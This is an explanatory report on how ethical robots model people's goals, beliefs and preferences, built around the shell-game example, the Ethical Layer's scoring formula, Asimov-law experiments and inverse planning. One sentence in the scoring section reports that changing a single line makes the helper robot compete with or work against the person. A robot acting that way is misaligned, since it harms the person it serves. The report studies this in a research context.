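# What a robot must know about people to act ethically: modelling their goals, preferences and next actions

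## The shell game and what the helping robot has to know

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence and robotics concerned with building machines that take moral considerations into account when they act. For a robot that works among people, much of the problem is predicting what they are about to do, how its own behaviour will change that, and whether they will end up better or worse off. Humans do this for one another all day, mostly without noticing. Psychologists call the ability theory of mind, and roboticists have tried to give machines some version of it for over two decades. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (Jung, 2026) traces the effort to Brian Scassellati's 2002 work on a humanoid robot.

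Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) posed the problem as a thought experiment in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. A woman is playing a shell game in which a man hides a ball under one of several cups, shuffles them, and takes bets on where it is. The man is a swindler, but the woman has brought her robot assistant, Walter, whose X-ray vision lets it see the ball through the cup. Walter points out the correct cup and stops her whenever she is about to choose a wrong one.

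Suppose there are three cups, the ball is under the middle one, and the woman is reaching for the left. X-ray vision gives Walter the position of the ball. Everything else Walter needs is information about her. Vanderelst and Winfield mention that Walter should "know" that pointing at a cup will cause her to select it, that she has goals and preferences, and that losing money is unpleasant. Divided a little more finely, and with her mistake about the ball added, the list runs:

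- where she is heading: her hand is moving towards the left cup;
- what she is trying to achieve: she wants to win the bet;
- what she wrongly believes: she thinks the ball is under the left cup;
- how she will react to Walter: if it points at the middle cup, she will switch;
- how the outcomes will feel to her: losing money is unpleasant and winning is good.

Saying that Walter "knows" one of these things means only that its program stores the information and uses it to choose what to do.

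### Telling the terms apart

The movement of her hand is the only item on the list that a camera could record. Premack and Woodruff (1978), whose paper gave the field its name, spoke of a "theory" of mind because nobody can observe mental states directly, but attributing them to others makes it possible to predict behaviour. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah short films of a person who could not get at some bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought she had understood what the person was trying to do, though they conceded that this first experiment could not rule out simpler explanations.

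Researchers have since proposed many more definitions of theory of mind. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, considered several and settled on the ability to explain and predict the actions of oneself and of other intelligent agents. For Walter's purposes, it helps to define it more specifically as the ability to explain and predict what someone does by attributing goals, beliefs, preferences and feelings to them.

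A goal is the end a person is trying to reach, and the woman's goal is to win. Her immediate target is the object or place she is heading for now, which is the left cup. The two are easy to confuse because reaching a target is normally a step towards a goal. (In the robot experiment that Vanderelst and Winfield based on the scene, the person's "goal" is the button she is walking towards.) But in the shell game, the left cup is the wrong choice, so a robot that mistook it for her goal and lifted it for her would make her lose sooner.

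When Winfield (2016) described the scene in his blog post *The Dark side of Ethical Robots*, a reader commented that a real shell game usually has no correct cup, presumably because the operator has palmed the ball. Pointing to a cup then doesn't help the player. The useful advice is to keep her money and walk away, and a robot has a basis for giving it only if it represents what she wants from the game as well as which cup she wants to lift.

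A belief is what a person takes to be true, whether or not it is. Developmental psychologists use the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, to test whether children understand that beliefs can be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* describes the best-known version. A puppet called Sally puts a toy in one place and leaves the room, and a second puppet, Anne, moves it. When Sally comes back, the child has to say where she will look. Four-year-olds mostly name the place where Sally left the toy, while three-year-olds typically name the place where it is now. A robot that made the younger children's mistake would expect the woman to choose the middle cup, where the ball is, and would find no reason to help her.

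Once her hand starts moving, Walter could predict her choice from the movement alone. Her belief still matters because it explains the movement. A woman who wants to win and thinks the ball is on the left reaches for the left cup. So does a woman who knows exactly where the ball is and is losing on purpose to please a child. The first woman lacks information, while the second would rather Walter kept quiet. Researchers are now building robots for such cases. The test tasks in *MindHelper* (2026) require a simulated robot to notice when someone is wrong about something, such as where an apple is, and to step in only once the mistake gets in the person's way. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), Kolb, Garg and colleagues have a robot estimate what a human teammate believes about a household, both in simulation and on a physical machine.

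The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". This comparison distinguishes a preference from simply wanting something. In the shell game, the player's goal is to win, while her preferences rank winning above not betting, and not betting above losing.

A helper often needs to know more than the order of someone's preferences. Suppose the game is honest but Walter's X-ray vision fails, so the woman would have to guess among the three cups, and Walter must advise her whether to play at all. If losing has a value of 0 and winning a value of 10, weighting each outcome by its probability makes a one-in-three chance of winning worth 10 × 1/3, or about 3.3. If keeping her stake is worth 4 to her, she should walk away; if it is worth 2, she should play. The right advice changes even though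 she ranks the outcomes the same way in both cases. So "preference" has to include how much more she wants one outcome than another. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found formal ways to express this in numbers.

Valence is how good or bad an outcome feels to the person it happens to. Barlassina, in *Valence*, says an experience has valence if it feels pleasant or unpleasant. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, cites evidence that people weighing up options imagine each one, respond to it with feeling, and generally take the one that feels best overall, provided it doesn't clash with their existing goals. Valence therefore helps to produce preferences, but people can still prefer an outcome that feels bad. The woman may prefer finding out that the man is a cheat to carrying on in happy ignorance, even though finding out will feel bad. A robot that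 knew only her preferences would make the right choice for her but would not know that she was about to be upset.

### By theory or by simulation

Philosophers and psychologists have two main accounts of how people understand and predict each other. According to theory-theory, they unconsciously apply a theory, or body of rules, about how people work. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) is the "law of the practical syllogism": if someone wants an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, they will decide on that action. Given the woman's wish to win and her belief about the left cup, the rule predicts that she will lift that cup. Theory-theorists disagree about where the rules come from. Some think children develop them roughly as scientists do, revising a hypothesis when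 its predictions fail, while others think many of them are innate. The phrase "theory of mind" suggests this account, a bias criticised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but many scholars use it for the ability however it works, as this report does.

Simulation theory holds that people can mostly do without such a rulebook, because they can use their own minds as models of other people's. A chess player who wants to anticipate her opponent imagines sitting on the other side of the board, works out what she would do with the opponent's aims and beliefs, and expects the opponent to do the same. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two accounts to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather: calculating from aerodynamics, or building a model and trying it. To simulate someone accurately, a person must set aside whatever she knows or wants that the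 other person doesn't. People do this imperfectly, so they tend to assume that others know what they know. Walter would be very prone to this error, because with its X-ray vision it is certain to know something the woman does not.

A robot can implement the first account fairly directly. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, observes that on one reading it means choosing a class of cognitive models, such as the belief-desire-intention model, for which programming languages already exist. An engineer doesn't have to write every rule by hand, since Winfield also counts programs that learn the rules behind another agent's behaviour as theory-theory.

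The second account is harder to build, and the word "simulation" causes confusion. Engineers say that a robot simulates a person when it runs a computer model of her movements. Philosophers would call that model a small theory, because it consists of general assumptions about how people move. They use "simulation" to mean reusing the machinery that produces one's own behaviour to understand someone else's, which works only as far as the two are alike. Daniel Dennett illustrated this limit with a suspension bridge. Someone who imagines being a bridge in a high wind gets the answer from what she knows of physics. Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman, who both defended simulation theory, agreed that simulating a radically different system takes a theory, but replied that human beings are similar enough to one another to do without one. That reply is little help to a robot trying to understand a woman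 at a gaming table, because the robot is built so differently from her.

Winfield makes much the same distinction. In his experiments on safety and ethics, the robot simulates itself but predicts others with a simple theory, roughly that a moving agent will continue in the same direction at the same speed unless something is in its way. He calls this a hybrid, and reserves pure simulation for a robot that models another robot exactly as it models itself.

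A robot can still reuse some of its own machinery to model people. Winfield endorses Jesse Gray and Cynthia Breazeal's argument that this works at the basic level of actions and their consequences, because humans and robots both sense and act in a physical world. Walter presumably has a planner, a program that finds actions to reach a given goal. If Walter runs the planner with the woman's goal, and with her belief about the ball instead of Walter's own, it returns "lift the left cup", which comes close to simulation in the full sense.

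Heal proposed a similar division of labour for humans: simulation handles the rational steps from beliefs and desires to decisions, and theory handles the rest, such as what a drug will do to someone's state of mind. Walter has to rely on theory for a lot, because it has no feelings about losing money, and Winfield says explicitly that his robots neither have feelings nor model them. Knowledge of how a person reacts to a pointing arm or to a loss has to come from a theory, either programmed or learned. Cuzzolin proposes as a general principle that a machine with no evidence about others should simulate them with its own thinking process, partly because children seem to begin that way. But children begin among people like themselves, so for a robot the principle looks sound for the planning step and doubtful beyond it.

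### What makes the robot "ethical"

Vanderelst and Winfield call Walter an ethical robot, meaning one that ideally evaluates the consequences of its actions and can justify its choices morally. In the shell game, this means predicting how each available action would affect the woman and taking the one that leaves her best off. The label does not make Walter a moral agent, since they regard robots as tools and hold that humans are always responsible for what robots do.

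A robot could instead follow fixed prohibitions. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) give everyday examples, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove, not serving peanuts to a person with a nut allergy, and not pointing a knife at anyone. They collect such rules into plain-language "constitutions" and put these in the prompt of the AI model that controls the robot. With the best machine-generated constitution, the model's verdicts on their safety benchmark matched human verdicts 84.3% of the time. To follow such rules, a robot needs some facts about people, such as their allergies, but little knowledge of their goals or beliefs. Walter could obey them all by standing still while the woman loses her money.

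A robot that weighs the effects of its actions also has to weigh the effects of standing still. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes robots that count the harm of failing to intercept someone heading for danger as well as the harm of colliding with them. Weighing effects can also favour breaking a rule. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) discuss a robot that acts "against the rules" because otherwise a person would fall into a hole.

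Working systems mix the two approaches. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to harm a human or to stand by while a human comes to harm, and no robot could obey the second half without predicting what will happen to people. Winfield describes his own robots as consequentialist, meaning that they judge actions by their results, and says their rules are based on Asimov's. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, also notes the robots' resemblance to Asimov's laws.

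Researchers dispute whether ethical behaviour requires a model of minds, and Winfield accepts that it may not. But a robot that chooses actions by predicting their effects will act on any errors in its predictions. If Walter assumes that the woman trusts it, but she thinks it is the swindler's accomplice, Walter will point at the middle cup and she will choose a different one.

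## How a robot predicts and scores outcomes before it acts

Vanderelst and Winfield also built a working version of Walter. At the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, a Nao, a humanoid robot 60 cm tall, played the helper, and a second Nao played the woman. This proxy human followed its own simple program, and the helper had to treat it as the person in its care. Two large buttons on the floor, left and right, replaced the cups, and a robot pressed one by walking onto it. A correct press counted as a reward and a wrong press as a penalty. Instead of using X-ray vision, the helper received the right answer at the start of each trial.

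The helper's ordinary controller handled walking and avoiding obstacles. The Ethical Layer, a control module above it, predicted and scored the outcome of each possible action before the robot acted. It ran about once a second, using positions from four overhead cameras, and could override the controller.

### One pass through the Ethical Layer

Each pass starts from a fixed list of five actions. The helper can do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, stand still and point left, or stand still and point right.

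The layer then infers the proxy's immediate target by comparing the direction in which the proxy is moving with the direction from the proxy to each button. It picks the button that makes the smaller angle. If the proxy is walking 10 degrees off the line to the left button and 50 degrees off the line to the right one, the layer picks the left button. The rule always returns one of the two buttons, even if the proxy is walking out of the arena. Researchers have better ways to infer a person's goal, but this one needs only the proxy's velocity and the positions of the proxy and the two buttons.

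Next, for each of the five actions, the layer extends both robots' paths at their estimated speeds. Obstacle avoidance makes both Naos stop when they come within 0.5 m of each other, so if the extended paths come that close, the layer predicts that both robots will stop there. Otherwise, it predicts that each robot will reach its destination. For the two pointing actions, it also assumes that the proxy will take whichever button the helper points at to be the correct one, drop its current target and go there.

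That gives a predicted final position for the proxy under each action, which the layer converts into a score, q:

q = 1/(1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

In this formula, d is the distance in metres from the proxy's final position to the wrong button. The formula is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. The score is 0.5 when d is 0.25, and the 10 controls how steeply the curve rises. If the proxy ends up on the wrong button, d is 0 and the score is 1/(1 + exp(2.5)), or 0.076. The score is 0.924 at half a metre from the button and 0.9994 at one metre.

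Finally, the layer compares the five scores. If the highest exceeds the lowest by more than 0.2, the layer makes the robot carry out the highest-scoring action. In the helping robot, only the proxy's score counts. Changing the one line of code that sets this rule produces a robot that competes with the person or works against her.

Suppose the buttons are 2 m apart, the left one is wrong, and the proxy is walking towards it. Suppose also that the helper could reach either button first without crossing the proxy's path. The five predictions then look like this:

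| Helper's action | Predicted end point of the proxy | d (m) | q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | On the left button | 0 | 0.076 |
| Walk to the left button | Half a metre short of it, facing the helper | 0.5 | 0.924 |
| Walk to the right button | On the left button | 0 | 0.076 |
| Point left | On the left button | 0 | 0.076 |
| Point right | On the right button | 2 | above 0.9999 |

The gap between highest and lowest is 0.92, so the helper points right. With the real robots, when the proxy set off for the wrong button, the helper waved its arms towards the correct one and the proxy switched. The helper did not intervene when the proxy set off for the correct button. Vanderelst and Winfield show three runs of each case.

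The helper does nothing when the proxy is already heading for the correct button, but the scores barely favour any one action. Four of the five actions score above 0.9999, and pointing at the wrong button scores 0.076. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is again 0.92, so under the rule the robot should carry out the best action, but that action leads the next three by a few millionths at most. Vanderelst and Winfield don't explain how the program chose among the four.

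A companion paper, *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017), used a different rule, under which the best action must score at least 0.2 higher than the second best. That would settle the tie, because the robot would carry on as it was. But in the table's example, pointing right scores less than 0.08 higher than blocking the proxy, so the helper would do neither, and the proxy would walk onto the wrong button.

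### What the score counts

The formula distinguishes losing from the woman's top two outcomes, winning and not betting, but it scores those two almost the same. A proxy that stops one metre from the wrong button and presses nothing scores 0.9994. If it goes on to press the correct button two metres away, its score rises by less than 0.0006, and the layer ignores differences hundreds of times larger than that.

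This is probably because the formula comes from experiments about physical danger, where d was the distance from a hazardous spot. Somebody one metre from a hazard is about as safe as somebody two metres from it, so a curve that flattens out makes sense there. It makes less sense for a bet, because staying away from the wrong cup wins nothing.

The score also doesn't measure money or feeling. It is the same whether the woman has bet a coin or a month's rent, and whether losing would barely bother her or upset her badly. The program uses a short distance to a button in place of Walter's knowledge that losing is unpleasant.

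The layer assumes that she will go wherever the robot points. This was true in the laboratory because the experimenters had programmed the proxy to obey. If a woman distrusted Walter, the layer would keep scoring the gesture above 0.9999, once a second, until she lifted the wrong cup, because nothing in the layer revises the assumption when it proves false.

### Holes, hazards and Asimov's laws

The method goes back to *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014), which starts from a robot and a human both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot has four possible moves, and each gets a danger rating from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal) for the robot and another for the human. If the robot stands still or veers left, it is safe (0) but the human falls in (10). If it carries straight on, both fall in. If it veers right, it bumps into the human at low speed, which rates 4 for each of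 them. If every move leaves the human equally safe, the robot does what is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the move that is least dangerous for the human, which here is veering right.

The component that runs these simulations is called a consequence engine, and it was tested on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. The engine updated every half second, and because its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, it could simulate 300 seconds in that interval. This was enough to compare about 30 actions, each simulated 10 seconds ahead. The programmers defined the actions as a grid of points the robot could drive to. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in the software, and a second e-puck, which couldn't detect it, drove straight towards it. In every run, the ethical robot left its route, intercepted the second one, and then continued to its destination.

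By 2017 the method had moved to the Naos, and the list of things the robot took for granted about the person had become explicit. Vanderelst and Winfield made four assumptions:

- she walks in a straight line to her target;
- her safety depends on her distance from the dangerous location;
- she stops when she comes within 0.5 m of the robot;
- she prefers the robot to follow her orders.

The robot worked out the proxy's target from the direction its head was facing, which was easy because the proxy turned its head towards its destination. The robot could then go to either of the two locations in the arena, one of them dangerous, or to one of three points along the proxy's path where it might intercept the proxy. It discarded any point that the proxy would reach first. The robot could walk at about 8 cm per second and the proxy at about 3, so the robot could usually get there in time.

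Four experiments, with five trials of each, tested whether the robot followed Asimov's three laws in order of priority: keep humans from harm, obey orders, and protect itself. In the first, the robot's default destination was dangerous and nobody had ordered it there, so the layer sent it to the safe location instead. In the second, the proxy gave a spoken order to go to the dangerous location, and the robot went. In the third, the proxy walked towards danger, and the robot intercepted it, ending up nearer the hazard than the proxy did. In the fourth, the robot had an order to go elsewhere while the proxy was in danger. It intercepted the proxy first, then carried out the order.

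The scoring enforced this ranking with a cut-off. If the person's predicted safety score was 0.75 or less, nothing else counted. Above 0.75, the robot's own safety and its obedience also counted. With the sigmoid as given, 0.75 corresponds to a distance of about 36 cm, so if the robot predicted that the person would be 40 cm from the hazard, it also considered the other two factors. Vanderelst and Winfield set the curve's two parameters arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results. That is reassuring about the robot's behaviour in this arena, but nobody measured how dangerous any given distance was.

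They describe the model of the human as "potentially the most challenging component of the Ethical Layer", but argue that it only has to be as elaborate as the robot's job requires. They cite a shop robot that predicts when to approach a customer, and RIBA, a nursing robot that uses a model of the body to estimate how comfortable a patient is while it lifts her out of bed. This seems right for a machine with one job, but it is less helpful for a household robot that people expect to do many different tasks.

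By default, the robot treated the proxy as unaware of danger, but in some experiments that Winfield described in 2018, it could update this one part of its human model during a trial. The robot could call out "danger!", and if the proxy replied "ok, understood", the robot reclassified it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it walk on towards the hazard. This is a rudimentary way to find out what someone knows and to leave her alone if she has chosen the risk, though the robot accepts her reply without checking it.

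### Two people in danger at once

In their e-puck work, Winfield and colleagues later added a second proxy human, which headed for the hole at the same time as the first and from the same distance. Over 33 runs, the robot saved one proxy 16 times, both 3 times, and neither 14 times. In a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) used the videos to explain the failures. The robot had time to save one proxy, but it would start towards one, detect that the other was in danger too, turn round, and reach neither. The team had deliberately given it no rule for choosing, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule and partly because they wanted to test a balanced dilemma.

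Winfield reports that the Naos also switched targets. In three of five trials, the robot set off towards one proxy and then turned to the other, which he calls "pathologically indecisive". He attributes this partly to the continuous re-evaluation, in which the robot rescored everything about once a second and could choose a new action.

Vanderelst and Winfield introduced the 0.2 margin over the second-best action to stop needless switching. Winfield's remark that the code was identical suggests the margin was in force here, but if so, it wasn't enough. One possible reason is that the score is so steep near d = 0.25 that an 8 cm shift in someone's predicted end point changes q by about 0.2, and a walking robot's predictions can easily shift that far.

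The robot needed a way to stick to the choice it had already made. Knowing more about the two proxies would not have helped, because the experimenters had deliberately made them alike. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that in Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot facing two equal harms chooses between them at random and sticks to its choice.

### Replacing the single score

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues removed the formula, arguing that a single number makes the robot's reasons hard for people to follow and hard to verify formally, that is, to prove that the program always keeps to a stated rule. Their method of proof runs the decision program through every possible combination of inputs, and arbitrary numerical values make the number of combinations infinite or nearly so. *Practical Challenges in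 Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* describes an earlier proof for the e-puck robot that also avoided numbers, comparing outcomes by how severe they were and whether a human or a robot suffered them.

In the 2019 version, the simulation reports several measurements separately, such as how close the human gets to danger, how close the robot gets to danger, and how far the robot ends up from where it was told to go. The decision program compares two actions first on the human's danger, then, if that doesn't decide between them, on obedience, and finally on the robot's own danger. A planner proposes points where the robot could intercept the human, but only if every action already being considered would let the human get too close to a hazard. A recorder called an ethical black box logs what the robot predicted and why it chose its action, so that an investigator can reconstruct the decision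 later.

With this design, Bremner and colleagues could prove that the robot's choices respect Asimov's laws, given its beliefs. The proof does not show that those beliefs are true, and they had hardly changed. The robot still assumed that the person would walk in a straight line to an object and stop half a metre from the robot, and it now assumed explicitly that she did not know which objects were dangerous. A verified decision could therefore still rest on a wrong belief about her. On the real robots, the predicted walking times were somewhat off, so in one experiment the helper reached the proxy from the side when it should have been waiting in its path. It still stopped the proxy because it replanned about once a second. Frequent replanning had made the robot dither between two people, but here it made up for a bad prediction about one person. Bremner and colleagues describe one demonstration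 trial per experiment, chosen as representative of several, and a Nao again stood in for the human.

The robots in these helping, Asimov and dilemma experiments never had to predict a real person. *Towards robots with common sense* (Winfield, 2024) still argues that a simulation inside the robot is a practical starting point for social robots. But the experiments are now old, and most of the recent work on robot safety starts from a different approach.

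### Ethical robots in 2025 and 2026

The arena contained only two locations and two robots, so a programmer could write down everything that mattered, which would be much harder for a kitchen. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) distinguishes physical safety, for which engineers have good mathematics, from semantic safety, which covers common-sense constraints about the world. Listing all of those constraints is infeasible, and even defining a set of variables that captures both the physical scene and its meaning is extremely hard. The distance d served as such a variable in the shell game, but it did not account for winning.

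Google DeepMind uses a vision-language model, an AI system that takes in both images and text, to make the judgement. Sermanet and colleagues recall that in 2009, when asked about building Asimov's laws into a machine, roboticists answered that the laws "are in English". By 2025 being written in English was no longer an obstacle, as the team's own plain-language constitutions show.

In this set-up, the model receives a picture, a description of the situation, an instruction and a list of rules, and answers whether the instruction breaks a rule. In one example, a robot chef preparing a meal for a waiting customer was told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, identified the fire hazard, cited the rule, and proposed turning off the stove first. It used general knowledge, rather than a formula written for stoves, to predict that an unattended flame might start a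 fire, whereas the Ethical Layer had to compute each consequence from positions and speeds.

Sermanet and colleagues measure "desirability" rather than safety because it covers people's preferences as well as their injuries. They acknowledge that desirability varies between individuals, but they settle each case by a vote among human raters. That is a reasonable way to make a benchmark, but the label records what most people would want, so the model can't learn anything from it about the person in front of it.

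In Google DeepMind's own robots, this kind of judgement is one of several layers. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system that reasons about safety before acting and triggers separate low-level controls, for instance to avoid collisions. The Ethical Layer and the Nao's obstacle avoidance divide the work similarly.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a set of tests that measure how well such models foresee harm. The tests cover, among other things, predicting the most likely injury in a given scenario and respecting the limits of a particular robot body. Models did worse with images and video than with text. Small models and models with less computing time also generally did worse, which is a problem for a robot that has to react before somebody falls. According to *ARC* (2026), all the leading models in that evaluation, including GPT-5,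 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, violated constraints at least 30% of the time when they had to deal with the robot's body, physics and vision together.

That figure comes from 2025 models and is probably out of date. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, along with a further test, ASIMOV-Agentic. In November it released another model, which Parada (2026) describes in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety.

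Some researchers have kept the separate ethical module and changed what goes into it. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, cite the Ethical Layer as a forerunner and criticise its reliance on fixed rules. Their module reads a written description of a robot arm's task, and a language model trained on everyday moral judgements estimates the probability, p, that the task is unsafe. The risk score is

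R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V

where U is high when the model is unsure of its verdict and V is the variance of its probabilities. If R reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe pose. The weights are hand-set, as they were in 2016. They also seem partly at odds with each other, because with only two possible verdicts V is highest when the model is sure.

The classifier was right on about 73% of held-out examples, but it classified 419 of 1,285 unsafe descriptions, nearly a third, as acceptable. The robot-arm tasks were simulated. A bigger difference from the Ethical Layer is that the module doesn't predict anyone's movements and can only respond by stopping. If Walter stopped in a safe pose, the woman would lose.

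Other papers question whether a robot should score single outcomes. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) observes that giving outcomes numerical values builds in a consequentialist view of ethics, and adds a module that works from moral reasons instead. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises consequence engines for judging only one action or a short plan at a time. It proposes judging whole courses of behaviour and keeping a running total of departures from acceptable conduct, which it calls "mechanical guilt". A robot that hesitates until two people fall into a hole seems to support this approach, because each of its choices was defensible when it made it.

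*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) describes a robot that uses information about individual people to decide whether to interrupt a task. Its software keeps ethical profiles and a status for each user, and runs an internal negotiation in which stand-ins for the users exchange offers. It creates the stand-ins when a negotiation starts and deletes them at the end, so that it doesn't store sensitive data permanently. This is good for privacy, but a robot that has to learn someone's habits over months will need to keep some information about that person.

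The idea of trying out actions in advance has lasted longer than the formula. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoid robots generate hypothetical outcomes and select the safest plan, much as the Nao did. Their story opens with someone asking for a "nice and toasty" bath. A robot that scored only safety would presumably run the bath lukewarm despite the request.

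## Inferring goals and beliefs from what a person does

The Ethical Layer used a single angle to guess where the proxy human was going. It gave no measure of how reliable the guess was and no reason why anyone would go there. Inverse planning can supply both. It infers someone's goals and beliefs by finding which ones would make the observed actions sensible, in effect running a planner in reverse, from the actions back to the goal.

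Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare inferring goals from actions with vision. Vision does the reverse of computer graphics, recovering a scene from an image that many different scenes could have produced. Actions are also ambiguous. A woman who stops in the street, turns round and runs the other way may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have posted a letter and set off on her next errand. To choose between such explanations, an observer needs assumptions about how people with a given goal behave.

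### From steps to probabilities

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how probable each goal was before the person moved. P(actions | goal), which the planner calculates, is how likely someone with that goal would be to act as she did. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the robot works out the right-hand side for every goal on its list and scales the results to add up to 1.

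If the planner modelled people as always taking the best action, one step off the best route to a goal would permanently rule out that goal. Baker and colleagues therefore assume noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better actions more often but not always. In their model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where actions that leave a shorter journey to the goal have higher value. The parameter β sets how reliably a person picks the best action. At β = 0 she moves at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the best action.

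Suppose there are two cups, at the left and right ends of a long table, and the woman starts in the middle. Let b be β times the difference in value between a step towards the cup she is heading for and a step away from it. She steps towards that cup with probability exp(b)/(exp(b) + 1), which is 73% when b is 1 and 57% when b is 0.3. A step to the left is therefore exp(b) times as likely if she is heading for the left cup as if she is heading for the right one. If both cups are equally likely at the start, three steps to the left make the odds exp(3b) to 1 that she is heading for the left cup. Those odds are about 20 to 1 (a probability of 95%) when b is 1, and about 2.5 to 1 (71%) when b is 0.3.

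| Steps to the left | Probability of the left cup, b = 1 | Probability of the left cup, b = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 57% |
| 2 | 88% | 65% |
| 3 | 95% | 71% |
| 10 | above 99.9% | 95% |

The woman moves the same way in both columns, and only the robot's assumption about her differs. If Walter has to be 90% sure of her target before intervening, it waits for three of her steps if it assumes b = 1 and eight if it assumes b = 0.3, by which time she may have lifted the cup. But setting b too high makes the robot overconfident. If her steps are really as erratic as b = 0.3 implies, a robot that assumes b = 1 will be 95% sure after three steps and wrong nearly three times in ten.

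The starting probabilities matter too. Suppose she has been saying that the right cup looks lucky, so the robot starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of that cup. Three steps to the left then raise the probability that she wants the left cup to 83% with b = 1, but only to 38% with b = 0.3, so a robot using b = 0.3 still expects her to turn round.

Baker and colleagues chose the value of β that best reproduced the judgements of human observers. This value therefore measures how reliable people expect others to be, which may differ from how reliable people actually are.

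### Aliens in a maze

To test whether people reason this way, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. The participants learned that the dot was an intelligent alien on its way to one of the goals. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and rated how likely it was that the alien had each goal in mind at an earlier point.

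The researchers compared these ratings with the output of four programs. Three used inverse planning with different assumptions about goals, and the fourth used a rule of thumb. The figures are correlations with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Assumption about the alien | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| It may change its goal on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
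| It may have a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Its goal is whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The simplest form of inverse planning did worst, and the rule of thumb, which is similar to the Ethical Layer's angle rule, beat two of the three more elaborate programs. The program with a fixed goal could account for a detour only as noise, so it fitted best with a low β, which made it slow to learn from anything the alien did. A program that allowed the alien's goal to change could model the alien as more reliable and still account for the turns.

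The rule of thumb failed on a small set of cases. In some mazes, the alien's way was blocked by a wall with a gap that led straight to goal B. The alien ignored the gap and walked round the wall, and its next few steps could have led to either A or B. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien that wanted B would have gone through the gap. The rule of thumb was based only on the last step, so it made the two goals about equally likely. Inverse planning is therefore worth using when the evidence lies in something the person could have done but didn't. In most other cases, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, the two approaches gave similar answers, so the Ethical Layer's rule was reasonable for an arena with two buttons and nothing in between.

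These correlations show only agreement with human observers, because the alien had no real goal against which to check the inferences. A robot needs to know what a person actually wants. People are fairly good at guessing that, so matching their judgments is encouraging but indirect evidence that a robot could do it too.

### Heading for the wrong cup

All four programs assume that the alien knows the layout of the maze. But the woman in the shell game doesn't know where the ball is. Inverse planning over cups gives only a 95% probability that she wants the left cup. That cup is just her immediate target, and helping her reach it would make her lose. To work out that she wants to win and is mistaken about the ball, the robot has to infer her goal and her belief together.

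The same formula can do this if each entry on the robot's list pairs something she might want with something she might believe. Suppose the ball is under the right cup and she takes three steps to the left, with b = 1. Suppose also that, before she moves, there is a 5% chance that she is losing on purpose to please a child. If somebody blocked her view of the shuffle, she is equally likely to think the ball is on either side. If she had a clear view, say there is a 90% chance she knows it is on the right.

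| What she wants and believes | Blocked view | Clear view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To win, and thinks the ball is on the left | 90.5% | 52.0% |
| To win, and thinks the ball is on the right | 4.5% | 23.3% |
| To lose, and thinks the ball is on the left | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| To lose, and thinks the ball is on the right | 4.8% | 24.6% |

If her view was blocked, Walter can be fairly confident that she is making a mistake and would welcome help. If she saw everything and took the same three steps, the chance that she is mistaken is close to even. She may instead have wandered the wrong way for a moment, or she may know what she is doing. The robot can tell these cases apart by keeping track of what she was able to see, but not by watching her feet more closely.

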